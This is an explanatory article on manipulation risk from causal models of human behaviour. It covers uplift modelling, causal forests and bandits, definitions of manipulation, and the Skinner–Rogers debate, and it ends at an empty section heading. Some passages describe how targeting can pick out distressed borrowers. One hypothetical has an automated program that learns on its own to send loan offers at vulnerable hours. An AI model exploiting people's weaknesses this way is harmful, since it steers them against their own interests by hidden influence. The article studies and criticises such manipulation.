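# Manipulation risk from causal models of human behaviour

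## Causal models of behaviour, nudges and manipulation

A causal model of human behaviour estimates how people's choices would change if someone deliberately changed something about their situation, such as the wording of a letter, the default option or the time a message arrives. Governments, universities, advertisers and digital platform companies use these models to learn which interventions work and on whom. Manipulation risk is the danger that a person or an automated system will use the same knowledge to steer people by exploiting weaknesses in their judgement.

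The same statistical method can help people or harm them, as two invented examples show. A college wants students to renew their financial aid applications before a deadline. It texts a reminder to a random half of them and compares the two halves to learn which kinds of student file only if reminded. A lender of small, high-interest loans sends offers at random hours to learn which kinds of customer take a loan when the offer arrives late at night but would have ignored it at noon.

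### Predicting a choice and changing it

Either organisation could have begun with something easier. Past records would let the college predict who will miss the deadline, and let the lender predict who will borrow next month. Nobody could read off from those predictions what a message would do. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, explain the difference with rain. Someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast. Someone in a drought who wonders whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. They split the value of a decision accordingly:

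$$\frac{d\pi}{dX_0} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y) + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}$$

Here $\pi$ is the payoff, $X_0$ the action and $Y$ the outcome. The first term is the action's direct value, which depends on $Y$ and so requires a prediction. The second is the value the action has because it changes $Y$, which requires a causal estimate. Only the first term matters for an umbrella, which does not affect rain, and only the second for a rain dance, which has no use apart from rain. A lender needs a prediction to judge whether an applicant will repay, but a causal estimate to judge whether a midnight message will get someone to borrow. The college also needs a causal estimate to judge whether its reminders work.

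Both need to know a treatment effect, which is the difference between what a person does after an intervention and what the same person would have done without it. If $Y(1)$ is whether a student files after a text reminder and $Y(0)$ is whether she files without one, the effect on her is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same student, but if the reminders are assigned at random, the difference in filing rates between reminded and unreminded students of a given kind estimates the average effect for that kind. Statisticians call this a conditional average treatment effect (CATE), and marketers estimate it with "uplift models".

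Choosing recipients by their predicted behaviour can select different people than choosing them by how much a message would change that behaviour. Suppose a reminder raises one student's chance of filing for financial aid from 5 to 7 percent and another's from 50 to 65 percent. A college that texts the student most likely to miss the deadline picks the first and gains 2 percentage points. If it ranked students by treatment effect, it would pick the second and gain 15. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) reports a similar result at community colleges in New York, where giving priority to the students least likely to file was a poor way to target reminders.

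### Levers and objectives

A lever is a feature of someone's situation that, when changed, changes their behaviour. An objective is the quantity that an organisation, or an automated system working for it, tries to increase. The college's objective is the number of forms filed on time, and the lender's is the number of loans sold. A treatment effect doesn't include an objective, so a debt charity that got hold of the lender's estimates could use them to find the customers who would gain most from a block on late-night offers.

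The search for levers includes choosing whom to approach, which the college does by ranking its students, and what to say, which can have surprisingly large effects. *What's Advertising Content Worth?* (2010), by Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues, reports an experiment that randomly varied the content, interest rate and deadline in a South African lender's letters. The lender sold short-term, high-interest loans to the working poor and wrote to 53,194 people, most of them former clients in cities, according to *Marketing Effects in a Consumer Credit Market in South Africa*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that studies poverty. Showing fewer example loans, or adding a photograph of an attractive woman, raised demand about as much as cutting the interest rate by a quarter. The researchers also found it hard to predict which features would matter, which gives a lender good reason to run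 the experiment.

Timing can also be used to influence people. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) recounts an Australian newspaper's report of an internal Facebook document, which described how the company could tell from posts and activity when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "a failure". Facebook denied ever using this to target advertisements. The last choice is which psychological mechanism to use. The designers of the New York reminders tried to use loss aversion (people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain), plan-making and commitment. Other messages use anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement, or people's wish to do what others do.

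### Persuasion, coercion and nudging

Influence can be effective without being manipulative. In *Power and dignity*, a thesis on online advertising, Zardiashvili (2024) classifies influence by whether it changes a person's options or how she perceives them, and whether it leaves her an acceptable choice. If the lender argues that its loan costs less than an overdraft, it persuades with reasons. If it lowers the rate, it persuades with an incentive. If it threatens to call in an old debt unless the customer takes a new loan, it coerces her, because she fully understands her situation but has no acceptable choice. Manipulation, on this scheme, changes how she perceives the options so that she cannot properly choose between them. Zardiashvili concedes that manipulators rarely, if ever, bypass deliberation altogether, so the boundary is a matter of degree.

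Nudges fall into more than one category of this scheme. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the word for a change in how a choice is presented that shifts behaviour predictably, without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. Susser and colleagues hold that some nudges, such as nutrition labels, help people think, but they regard a cafeteria that sets healthy food at eye level as plausibly manipulative, since it relies on diners not noticing. A longer article, *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), adds that most nudges treat everyone alike, while manipulators usually target a particular person's weaknesses. A causal model removes much of that difference, because it is used to fit the nudge to the person.

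*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) offers a competing taxonomy. It lists exploitation separately from coercion and persuasion, and defines it as taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. For example, a lender that openly offers a ruinous loan to a person with no other source of money may exploit her without manipulating her, though the two are easily confused.

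### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities. Strictly, only the intended hiddenness is essential. Exploiting a vulnerability is the usual means, and close targeting makes the manipulation worse. They defend this view with two stories about a drinker who ought to abstain. If friends parade martinis in front of her and she gives in, they have tempted her but not manipulated her, because she knew what they were doing and could weigh it. If other friends secretly plan to keep her sober by posting articles about alcohol and weight gain where she will see them, they have manipulated her, even though she ends up doing what she thinks best. The harm lies in the process, because she acts for reasons that someone else planted.

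Sunstein objects that hiddenness is hard to define. He asks whether a government that prints grim pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, because any smoker can roughly guess why the pictures are there. They count an influence as hidden when it defeats assumptions people normally rely on. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the European Union's draft AI law, draws on the philosopher Radim Bělohrad to specify that an influence can count as hidden even when the content of the message is visible, if the intent behind it is not.

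Whether intent is hidden depends on whose intent is meant and how finely it is described. Every customer knows that a lender wants to lend, but she does not know that her offer came at midnight because a model showed that people like her were easiest to influence then. Susser and colleagues clearly mean to count that as hidden influence. They condemn an imagined psychiatrist who advertises to people with depression only at the hours when they feel worst, and they would worry about Uber if it secretly used a driver's unpaid bills to time its appeals to keep driving. But at that level of detail, the college also hid part of its intent. The New York texts named their sender and let students cancel, but they did not tell students that the wording played on loss aversion. A targeted version would also conceal why one student got a text and her neighbour did not.

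This problem can be resolved by asking whether the influence exploits a weakness or corrects one, a test that Susser and colleagues themselves apply to nudges. By this test, the plain reminder passes because it corrects a lapse, forgetting the form, while the midnight offer fails. A message that frightens students into doing what they already meant to do falls somewhere in between, close to the case of the friends with their articles.

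Researchers disagree about whether manipulation must be covert. A customer might know exactly why a lender writes to her at midnight, resent it, and borrow anyway. Susser and colleagues would say she acted for a bad reason, or was coerced if she truly could not resist, but was not manipulated. El-Sayed and colleagues can call the same message manipulative, because their definition is based on the exploitation of biases in ways that degrade a decision. They also cite work that counts stirring desires a person is conscious of but judges against as manipulation. This matters for safeguards, since disclosure would stop the midnight offer from being manipulative on the first view but not on the second. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, questions the harm instead. It argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that anyone who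 claims a loss of autonomy has to show it empirically.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Suppose now that an engineer set a program to maximise loans sold, and it selected midnight without anyone at the lender having thought of it. If manipulation requires someone who means to hide an influence, it is unclear who that is. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, start from this kind of case. They set out four axes along which definitions of manipulation vary, rather than offering a single definition, and explain what is difficult about each.

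A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. A causal diagram can reveal this incentive. If a path runs from the system's action (the hour of the message) through the customer's state (tired, worried about rent) to the reward (a loan sold), the system has an incentive to act on that state. It may still never do so if it lacks the data or training. A system has intent when it picks an action by reasoning or planning about the action's effect on the objective, a definition that implies nothing about consciousness. Intent is hard to test for when engineers cannot inspect what the system represents about the world. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking them is a poor way to measure it, because they may be mistaken and the question itself encourages them to answer yes.

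One proposal that Carroll and colleagues discuss counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off, on balance, without it. Harm in this sense is another treatment effect, measured on the customer's welfare instead of the lender's sales, and the lender has no commercial reason to estimate it. The definition also requires a decision about what "without it" means, because the answer depends on whether the customer would otherwise have received no offer, a daytime offer or a competitor's offer.

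Incentives and intent do not distinguish the two cases. A program that maximises filed forms has as strong an incentive to influence people as one that maximises loans, and it plans in the same way. Carroll and colleagues accept this, since a tutoring system with no incentive to change what students believe would be useless. The cases differ in covertness and above all in harm, which is also where the two accounts disagree most clearly. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation always does some harm, even to a person it benefits, though a greater good may justify it. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether harm belongs in the definition, and warn that deciding which influences are harmful involves contested value judgements. On intent, there may be a middle position, which they attribute to the philosopher Marcia Baron, that a manipulator need only pursue an aim and be reckless about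 the means. That would describe the lender who started the program and never asked why it chose midnight.

### From estimate to rule to action

Dividing the work into three steps makes much of the disagreement easier to handle. In a statistics blog post, *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems*, Jessica (2025) quotes a jointly written paper on why the division matters: people design automated decision systems to solve prediction problems, but once deployed, those systems amount to policy interventions. The following example illustrates the steps with invented numbers.

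| Step | College | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | A reminder raises filing by 15 points among students with an even chance of filing | A midnight offer raises borrowing by 8 points among customers who are behind on rent |
| Rule | Text the students with the largest estimated effect | Send midnight offers to the customers with the largest estimated effect |
| Action | The texts go out | The offers go out |

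The estimate may come from a randomised trial, a behaviour model or simulated respondents. Engineers fit a behaviour model to records of human choices so that it predicts the next choice under given inputs. Simulated respondents are language models that answer as a particular person or kind of person would. The objective enters through the rule, or targeting policy.

A bare estimate is not manipulation on either account, since nobody has yet used it on anyone. The trial behind it could be, because the lender had to send some midnight offers to learn what they do. Susser and colleagues have a separate term that fits the rule, "manipulative practices", which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. They judge practices because manipulation in the strict sense requires success, just as deceiving someone requires that they end up deceived. They call the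 strategy in the Facebook document manipulative "beyond any doubt" while leaving open whether the company ever carried it out. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica carried out its plan to play on voters' "inner demons", and they class that as a manipulative practice although its effect on voters is unknown. The lender's rule can therefore be criticised before it is used. The lender engages in the practice when it sends the offers, but it has manipulated a customer only once the hidden influence has affected her decision.

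Carroll and colleagues' axes apply at different steps of the same process. An incentive exists as soon as someone gives a system an objective and actions that reach people, and intent depends on how the system arrives at its rule. Covertness and harm depend on the people affected, so an auditor can confirm them only when the system acts, even if the rule makes them easy to predict. The steps are easier to separate at the college than on a platform whose software learns from live users. A recommender that trains on clicks can revise its rule while it acts, and may never produce an explicit estimate that anyone could examine beforehand.

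## How a causal model finds who can be influenced, and by what

Before the college can text the students whom a reminder would lead to file, it has to estimate the reminder's effect, which it can't observe in any individual student. Each student has two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ with a text and $Y(0)$ without one, each equal to 1 if she files and 0 if she doesn't. If the college texts a student and she files, it learns that her $Y(1)$ is 1. It can't tell whether her $Y(0)$ is also 1, because she might have filed anyway. Leaving her out next year wouldn't settle the question, because she would be a year older and would already have had one reminder.

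What the college can estimate is the conditional average treatment effect:

$$\tau(x) = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x]$$

Here $X$ is the known characteristics, $x$ is one combination of them (such as 24 years old, part-time, average grades), and $E$ is the average over everyone with that combination.

Random assignment makes this average observable. A coin toss has nothing to do with how organised or worried a student is, so students who get a text and students who don't have, on average, the same $Y(1)$ and the same $Y(0)$. The filing rate of the second group therefore shows what the first would have done without the text. If $T$ is 1 for students who got a text and 0 for the others, then

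$$\tau(x) = E[Y \mid T=1, X=x] - E[Y \mid T=0, X=x]$$

and both terms are plain averages from the college's records. The step fails if some kind of student had no chance of getting a text, since one of the averages is then empty. It also fails if a student who got the text passes the reminder on to a roommate who didn't.

### How a causal forest groups people

Ten yes-or-no characteristics divide students into 1,024 kinds. A trial with 25,000 students would have about 24 of each kind, half of whom would be sent a text, and an average over a dozen people depends mostly on chance. Some characteristics therefore have to be ignored. *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Athey and Imbens, 2015) chooses which ones with an algorithm that builds a "causal tree".

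The tree starts with everyone in one group and tries out many yes-or-no questions for dividing them. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, give a score for comparing the questions:

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{(n_1+n_2)^2}\,(\hat\tau_1 - \hat\tau_2)^2$$

The $n$'s are the sizes of the two groups, and the $\hat\tau$'s are the estimated effects in them. The score is high when the text works much better in one group than in the other, and low when one of the groups is tiny. Suppose dividing 1,000 students into 500 part-timers and 500 full-timers gives effects of 4 and 12 percentage points. The score is 0.25 × 0.08², or 0.0016. Separating 20 athletes, with an effect of 30 points, from 980 others, with an effect of 7.5, scores only about 0.0010, so the tree divides by part-time status. It then repeats the search inside each group until the groups are too small to divide. A causal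 tree therefore separates students by whether their filing depends on the text, whereas an ordinary prediction tree would separate them by how often they file.

A slightly different sample can produce quite a different tree, so a causal forest combines many. For the New York students, Athey and colleagues grew 3,000, each from a different random draw of the records. To estimate the effect on students with characteristics $x$, the forest counts how often each student $i$ in the trial ends up in the same final group as $x$ and turns the count into a weight $w_i$. The estimate is the difference between two weighted filing rates, $m_1$ for students with a text and $m_0$ for students without one:

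$$\hat\tau(x) = m_1 - m_0, \qquad m_t = \frac{\sum_{i:\,T_i=t} w_i\,Y_i}{\sum_{i:\,T_i=t} w_i}$$

In words, the forest compares students with and without a text who resemble $x$, and the trees determine what counts as resemblance.

An important precaution is to choose the groups using one part of the records and measure the effects using another. A tree that tries hundreds of questions will find some that separate strong responders from weak ones by chance, and measuring the effect on the same students then exaggerates the difference. Athey and Imbens call this precaution honest estimation. In their simulations, the resulting confidence intervals contained the true effect as often as they should. Hou and Fernández-Loría compared forests with and without it on 7,500 benchmark datasets and found that honest forests could need up to 27 percent more data to estimate individual effects equally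 well. They needed the most extra data where effects differed widely between people, which is also where targeting has most to gain.

### Predicting twice and subtracting

An analyst can also estimate these effects without a forest. She can fit one model to the customers who got a message and another to those who didn't, then subtract the second model's prediction from the first's for each customer. Or she can fit a single model that takes the message as an input and run it twice for each customer, with and without the message. *Three-in-One World Model* (2026) applies the second method to a large predictive model of customers. It holds the model's representation of a customer fixed, changes only the action and takes the difference between the predictions. Any behaviour model that takes the organisation's own actions as inputs can produce such estimates, but they are trustworthy only if the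 past actions varied for reasons unrelated to the customers.

Evidence on how well subtraction works is mixed. Radcliffe and Surry, in *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees* (2011), write that subtracting two separate models tends to fail badly in all but the simplest cases. They developed a rival method and sold software based on it. Singh (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests*, compared several methods on 13.98 million customer records released by Criteo, an advertising company. Customers in this dataset had been assigned to ads nearly at random. Singh used the Qini coefficient, which measures how much better a ranking of customers is than a random order. The single model scored 0.376, the two-model method 0.350 and a causal forest 0.252, though computing limits had restricted the forest to a small sample. The amount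 of randomised data seems to have mattered more here than the method.

An organisation with less data can let ordinary prediction do most of the work. Athey and colleagues first predicted how likely each student was to file without a text, and then assumed that the text adds the same amount $\beta$ to everyone's log-odds of filing:

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1 \mid X=x, T=t) = \alpha(x) + \beta t$$

If $\beta$ is 0.4, the text raises a student's probability from 5 to 7.3 percent, from 50 to 59.9 percent, or from 95 to 96.6 percent, so people near the middle respond most. Only $\beta$ has to come from an experiment, and in New York this shortcut ranked students better than the forest did. So a company that has detailed records of behaviour may need only a modest trial to start targeting by effect, if responses do follow this curve.

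### Persuadables, sure things, lost causes and sleeping dogs

Marketers sort customers by their two potential outcomes, with the message and without it. Persuadables buy only if they get the message. Sure things buy either way, and lost causes buy in neither case. Sleeping dogs buy only if the company leaves them alone. *Identifying who can be saved and who will be driven away*, a 2007 white paper from Stochastic Solutions, which builds such models, explains sleeping dogs using campaigns meant to keep customers from leaving. Many customers at risk of leaving are unhappy but too lethargic to act, and a phone call from their bank prompts them to go. Others resent the call, or learn from it that their contract is about to end.

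The following invented figures describe four groups of 1,000 people each.

| Group | Buy with a message | Buy without one | Purchases the message adds | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 88% | 20 | Sure things |
| B | 55% | 40% | 150 | Persuadables |
| C | 12% | 10% | 20 | Lost causes |
| D | 30% | 38% | −80 | Sleeping dogs |

Messaging everyone adds 110 purchases, fewer than messaging B alone, because the message stops 80 people in D from buying. A company that targets the people most likely to buy after a message would start with A. It would then count 900 sales, 880 of which it would have made without the message.

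Radcliffe and Surry report that US Bank made this mistake with a mailing for a high-value product. Mailing the 30 percent of customers whom a conventional model picked produced almost no extra sales. An uplift model picked a different 30 percent, who accounted for 90 percent of the extra sales that mailing everyone would have produced. In Stochastic Solutions' own case study, a European insurer reduced its customer loss rate from 32 to 28 percent by contacting everyone, and would have reduced it to about 27 percent by contacting only the right 70 percent. These are vendors' success stories and probably flattering, but the comparisons rest on control groups. A researcher quoted by Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, found it very hard to show that retention campaigns worked on average but really easy to show for whom they worked, using characteristics that firms can readily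 observe.

A trial only supports statements about groups, although names such as "persuadable" and "sleeping dog" suggest types of people. In B, purchases rise from 400 to 550. That would happen if 150 members were persuadables and nobody was a sleeping dog, but also if 550 were persuadables and 400 were sleeping dogs. No trial of a single message, however large, can distinguish the two cases, because nobody sees both outcomes for the same person. The seller doesn't need to distinguish them, since it earns the same in both.

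Now suppose the product is a loan that earns the lender $200 and costs the borrower $500, and B is people in financial distress. Messaging B brings 150 extra loans, which earn the lender $30,000 and cost the borrowers $75,000. The lender earns $30 per message in B and only $4 per message in A or C. If a message costs $5 to send, the most profitable policy is to message only B, and the lender can arrive at that policy without knowing that the people in B are in distress.

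A debt charity could use the same table to decide whom to protect. If it can block the lender's messages to 1,000 people, choosing B prevents 150 loans and saves borrowers $75,000. Choosing A, whose members borrow far more often, would prevent only 20 loans and save $10,000. Blocking the messages to D would increase borrowing, because they put 80 people off taking a loan. The charity uses the same numbers as the lender and differs only in its objective, which is to reduce borrowers' losses rather than increase the lender's earnings.

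Medical researchers already look for persuadables in order to help them. *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* (2026) applies uplift models to a national programme in which patients measure their blood pressure at home. Among 7,278 matched pairs of patients, 74.2 percent of those in the programme had their blood pressure under control after six months, compared with 69.0 percent of those outside it. Among patients whose blood pressure was too high at the start, the rates were 62.6 and 50.4 percent. The study also uses the models' most important features to make a simple rule by hand, which a clinic could apply without software.

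### Finding levers in words and prices

So far the search has been for people whom a fixed message would influence, but researchers can also search for influential messages. The simplest design is the one used for the South African loan letters, where the researchers varied each element separately and at random. They could then measure a photograph's effect by comparing all letters with one to all letters without one, whatever else the letters contained. This design can only test elements that someone has already thought of.

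*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) automates much of the work of coming up with text features to test. The researchers start with labelled texts, such as public comments at Californian council meetings rated as civil or uncivil. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into many features, to find the features that best distinguish the two kinds of text. A researcher picks promising ones, and the language model writes new texts while a chosen feature is turned up or down inside it. The resulting versions differ mainly in that feature. An experimenter can then randomly assign people to read different versions and measure what they do.

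Changing one feature of a text tends to change others, so a more civil comment may also be longer or vaguer, and readers may be reacting to that. Researchers usually try to avoid this problem by comparing only texts that are otherwise alike, using an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises each text. A poor embedding misses the unwanted changes, but a good one also captures how civil the text is, so no civil text has an uncivil counterpart to compare it with. Feldman and colleagues remove from the embedding whatever relates to the chosen feature and adjust for the rest. Their estimates came much closer to the truth in partly simulated data, where the true effect is known. Those simulations don't show how strongly real readers respond to such features.

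Prices and moments are easier to vary than style, and companies search them on a large scale. Midavaine, Fok and colleagues (2026), in *LCM-Promo*, describe a language model that iFood, a delivery platform, uses to win back lapsed customers in Brazil. The model reads a description of a customer, the day, the delivery shift and the available discounts. It then outputs a probability for each discount $d$ that this is the smallest one at which the customer would order. Adding up the probabilities gives a response curve:

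$$r_k(x) = P(T \le d_k \mid x)$$

Here $T$ is the customer's threshold. Suppose that 10 percent of customers of a given kind would order at full price, another 5 percent would need 10 percent off, and another 10 percent would need 20 percent off. A 20 percent discount then leads 25 percent of them to order, 15 percentage points more than with no discount.

In a month-long randomised comparison with iFood's previous system, the new one raised orders by 1 percent and cut promotion spending by 6 percent. The gain is small, but the company now divides customers and promotions much more finely, having gone from about 50 customer segments to over 1,000 clusters and from 10 sets of promotions to more than a million combinations.

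### Systems that learn levers by trying

A company can find what influences its customers without running a separate trial or building anything an analyst would call a model of them. It can use a contextual bandit, a program that repeatedly chooses among variants, such as different hours for sending a loan offer. For each customer, the program takes in the context (the lender's records about her), picks a variant and records whether she takes the loan. It then updates its estimate of how well that variant does in that context. It usually picks the variant with the highest estimate so far, but occasionally picks at random to keep learning about the others.

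The bandit can learn causal effects because some of its choices are random. Suppose the lender's bandit can send offers at breakfast, noon or midnight, and picks the hour at random for one offer in ten. After 9,000 offers to customers who are behind on rent, it has sent about 300 at each hour by random choice. If 12 percent of the midnight group borrow and 4 percent of the noon group do, the gap is more than three times its standard error. The gap estimates a conditional average treatment effect, although nobody at the lender set out to measure one, and the program will now send most of these customers their offers at midnight. Other designs don't keep such estimates and just make whatever preceded a sale more likely next time.

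*Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025), a guide for marketers, recommends a middle course, in which the company gradually refines who gets what but keeps some assignment random. Records of that kind have a further use, because they allow an analyst to test rules that nobody has ever run. Athey and colleagues do this with an identity that a shorter notation can express as follows. Let $\pi(x)$ be 1 if a rule would send a message to people with characteristics $x$ and 0 if it would not, and let $V(\pi)$ be the average outcome if everyone got what the rule prescribes. Then

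$$V(\pi) = E\left[\frac{M\,Y}{q}\right]$$

where $M$ is 1 for people whose actual treatment $T$ matches $\pi(X)$ and 0 for the rest, and $q$ is the probability with which the experiment gave each person the treatment she got.

To evaluate a targeting policy, the analyst keeps only the people in the experiment who happened to get what the policy would have given them, and weights them to stand in for everyone else. If a fair coin toss decided who got what, each of them counts twice. A lender can compare thousands of policies this way from one set of records. A regulator with the same records could estimate how the lender's current policy affects borrowers, if the records also include how the borrowers fared.

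### Learning by influencing people

All of these methods need data from earlier attempts to influence people. In the loan example, a trial that messages half of B causes about 75 extra loans and costs those borrowers $37,500 before the lender has any rule. Detecting smaller effects requires larger trials. The difference between 55 and 40 percent is clear with 500 people in each group, but the lender needs nearly 4,000 in each group to have a good chance of detecting the 2-point effect in A. A bandit keeps experimenting for as long as it runs.

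Old data can replace some new experiments. iFood's earlier system had to test every new discount separately in every customer segment, whereas its language model applies what it learned from other customers and offers. The model still learned from logs of real people reacting to promotions. Simulated respondents might further reduce the number of real people involved, to the extent that they react as people do.

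Experiments also have a downside when the intervention helps, because some people have to go without it. A ban on experimenting would hurt the charity as much as the lender, because neither could then find out whom the offers harm.

### Vulnerability that nobody looked for

A forest divides people by whatever column separates strong responders from weak ones. The lender's records may include the number of overdrafts last month or the hour at which a customer usually opens the app, though they have no column called "vulnerable". If people in distress respond more strongly to the offer, the forest will divide customers by these columns, and the lender's list of customers with high uplift will be a list of people in distress.

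This works even if nobody understands the characteristic. In Singh's comparison, the column that contributed most to differences in response was called "f8". Criteo had anonymised the data, so neither Singh nor anyone else who downloads them can tell what f8 measures. It could be a harmless browsing habit or a sign of compulsive shopping. Even so, the top fifth of customers in the best ranking accounted for 77.7 percent of the extra visits that the ads produced.

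In *AI, Behavioural Science, and Consumer Welfare*, Mills, Costa and Sunstein (2023) expect AI to find biases that psychologists have never described, as well as "leverage points", variables with an outsized effect on behaviour. Companies could use both to help consumers or to harm them. Their main example of an unexpected finding comes from researchers who used AI to analyse judges' decisions and found that they depended heavily on the defendant's mugshot. Mills and colleagues call the research on consumers very preliminary, so the concern is based more on how the method works than on known cases. They add that a company may be unable to explain to people why it needs a piece of sensitive data, because no theory connects that data to the behaviour.

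A strong response can also have a harmless cause. In New York, one of the best predictors of response was whether a student was still enrolled, which isn't a weakness. A borrower may respond to a loan offer because she is desperate, or because she needed a loan and hadn't known where to get one. The sales data would look the same in either case. To tell the two apart, the lender would have to estimate the offer's effect on a second outcome, such as missed rent payments three months later.

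### Where the estimates go wrong

Confounding is the main danger when the treatment wasn't randomised. If the lender's staff used to send midnight offers to customers who had been looking at the loan page, a naive comparison would attribute those customers' extra borrowing to the hour, even though they would have borrowed more often at any hour. Matching patients on their records, as the blood-pressure study did, removes recorded differences, but patients who join a monitoring programme may also be more motivated, which the records may not show. iFood's model has a similar weakness. In its training data, the discount at which a customer ordered is recorded as the smallest that would have worked, so a customer who would have paid full price is counted as needing the discount. When Midavaine and colleagues tested the model on data from a randomised trial, it did about as well as a forest trained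 on randomised data by two measures and worse by a third.

Larger models alone don't remove the problem. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) examines pretrained networks that estimate an average effect in a single pass over a dataset. It finds that the assumptions built in during pretraining can introduce confounding bias, and proposes a correction. *Evaluating Uplift Modeling under Structural Biases* (2026) notes that biases are common in online marketing data and that researchers have rarely studied how they affect uplift models.

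Even with perfect randomisation, the estimates are noisy. Athey and colleagues checked theirs by comparing predicted differences between students with actual ones, on a scale where a slope of 1 means perfect calibration and 0 means pure noise. They got slopes between 0.55 and 0.79, depending on the year and method, so a predicted gap of 10 points corresponded to a real one of roughly 6 to 8. In Singh's data, the forest's estimates showed with 95 percent confidence that an ad made a visit more likely for only 1.9 percent of the customers assessed, and less likely for 0.1 percent. The estimates for the other 98 percent were too uncertain to show an effect in either direction.

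This uncertainty protects people less than one might hope. A company that profits from the total across many people only needs a ranking that beats chance, even if it is wrong about particular individuals, and Singh's rankings beat chance easily. The uncertainty matters more to anyone using the same estimates to justify a decision about one person, such as a bank deciding whether a customer needs protection.

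Finally, an effect measured once may not last or carry over to other settings. Athey and colleagues' evaluation holds for new students drawn from the same population, and their average effect rose from 6.4 points in 2017 to 12.1 points in 2018, when the trial covered more colleges and used a somewhat different set of messages. A sale made within six weeks of a letter might have happened later without it. Customers can also get used to a trick. Mills and colleagues point out that models of complex social systems rarely stay useful for long. A fixed targeting policy will therefore tend to get worse at influencing people as they change, while a bandit that keeps experimenting can adapt and find what now influences them.

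## Whether understanding influence can be kept apart from using it

The lender and the debt charity could use the same table of treatment effects for opposite purposes. That suggests that knowing how to influence people is separate from influencing them, but several writers doubt that the two stay separate for long. Their arguments are mostly theoretical, and one way to test them is to ask what the lender needs besides its estimates. It needs an objective, such as selling loans, and a channel for reaching customers, such as their phone numbers. A sociologist who has the same table but neither of these influences no one. The lender also needs either its customers' permission or enough secrecy that they don't resist, since a customer who guessed why her offers always came at midnight might block the number.

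### Skinner and Rogers on who chooses the ends

In September 1956 the American psychologists B. F. Skinner and Carl Rogers debated the control of human behaviour at a conference in Chicago, and the journal *Science* published the exchange. Skinner, a behaviourist, explained what people do by the rewards and pressures in their surroundings. Rogers, a psychotherapist, tried not to direct his clients. They disagreed about whether psychologists should control people, but as Dooley points out in *Kuhn and Psychology*, neither man thought it necessary to prove that such control was possible.

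Skinner held that everyone controls others and is controlled by them. People condemn coercion and compulsion but accept inducement and persuasion, although in his view the four differ only in how well they work and how noticeable they are. He thought inducement and persuasion preserve an illusion of choice. He also thought that fear of control led people to reject sensible planning, and he expected a science of behaviour to end despotic rule before anything else.

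Rogers replied that the purpose of a science has to be chosen outside that science. In an example he borrowed from Skinner, metallurgists and engineers can work out how to build a bridge, but only after someone has decided that there should be one. In the same way, the lender can learn from a trial which hour sells the most loans, and from a longer trial how those loans affect borrowers, but it cannot learn from either trial how much weight to give sales and how much to give borrowers. Modern experimenters created the situation Rogers had in mind when they put a single behaviour model to both good and bad ends by changing its objective.

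In a separate article for teachers, *Implications of Recent Advances in Prediction and Control of Behavior*, Rogers wrote that clients become more confident and self-directing when a therapist is sincere, accepting and understanding. He believed that interrogators in Russia and Communist China had applied many of the same principles in reverse to break prisoners down before their confessions, though he admitted that no objective research had confirmed this. These principles could "build or destroy personality", and he left the choice to educators and the wider community.

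Skinner thought that "who will do the controlling" was the wrong question. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's excerpt from *Cumulative Record*, Chapter 32, he asks instead under what conditions people act like tyrants and under what conditions they act with good will. That question is useful to ask about a lender, because staff who earn a commission on every loan will look for different ways to influence borrowers than staff whose bonus depends on repayment. But somebody sets the commission for a purpose, so Rogers's question also applies to whoever sets it.

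Skinner also argued, more persuasively, that when a therapist declines to direct a client, control passes to other forces in the client's life, not to the client's inner self. Similarly, a lender that refuses to optimise the timing of its offers still has to send them at some hour, and the hour will affect who borrows, so some influence is unavoidable. But the lender's objective still matters, even when the channel is the same. An hour chosen for the convenience of staff will catch people at a weak moment only by accident, whereas a program that picks the hour that sells the most loans will select weak moments whenever people borrow more at those times.

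Rogers also thought that the knowledge could make people harder to influence. He described an experiment by the psychologist Richard Crutchfield, who led people to believe that the rest of their group had given a plainly wrong answer. The false majority strongly influenced about a third of responses, but some people hardly gave way. Those people resembled children from democratic homes and clients who had received warm, accepting therapy, so Rogers suggested that educators already knew much about how to raise independent people. He was right to call this somewhat speculative, because a resemblance between two groups doesn't establish that the upbringing caused the independence.

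In a 1971 essay on Skinner (chomsky.info), the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked the premise that Skinner and Rogers shared. He distinguished Skinner's laboratory work on conditioning from Skinner's speculations about human behaviour in general, and questioned whether the speculations had much scientific standing. Doubt was reasonable in the 1950s, when, as Rogers conceded, hardly anyone had put the new psychology to wide use. Today a lender can find out whether a particular offer influences customers by running a randomised trial.

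### The case for keeping AI systems ignorant of people

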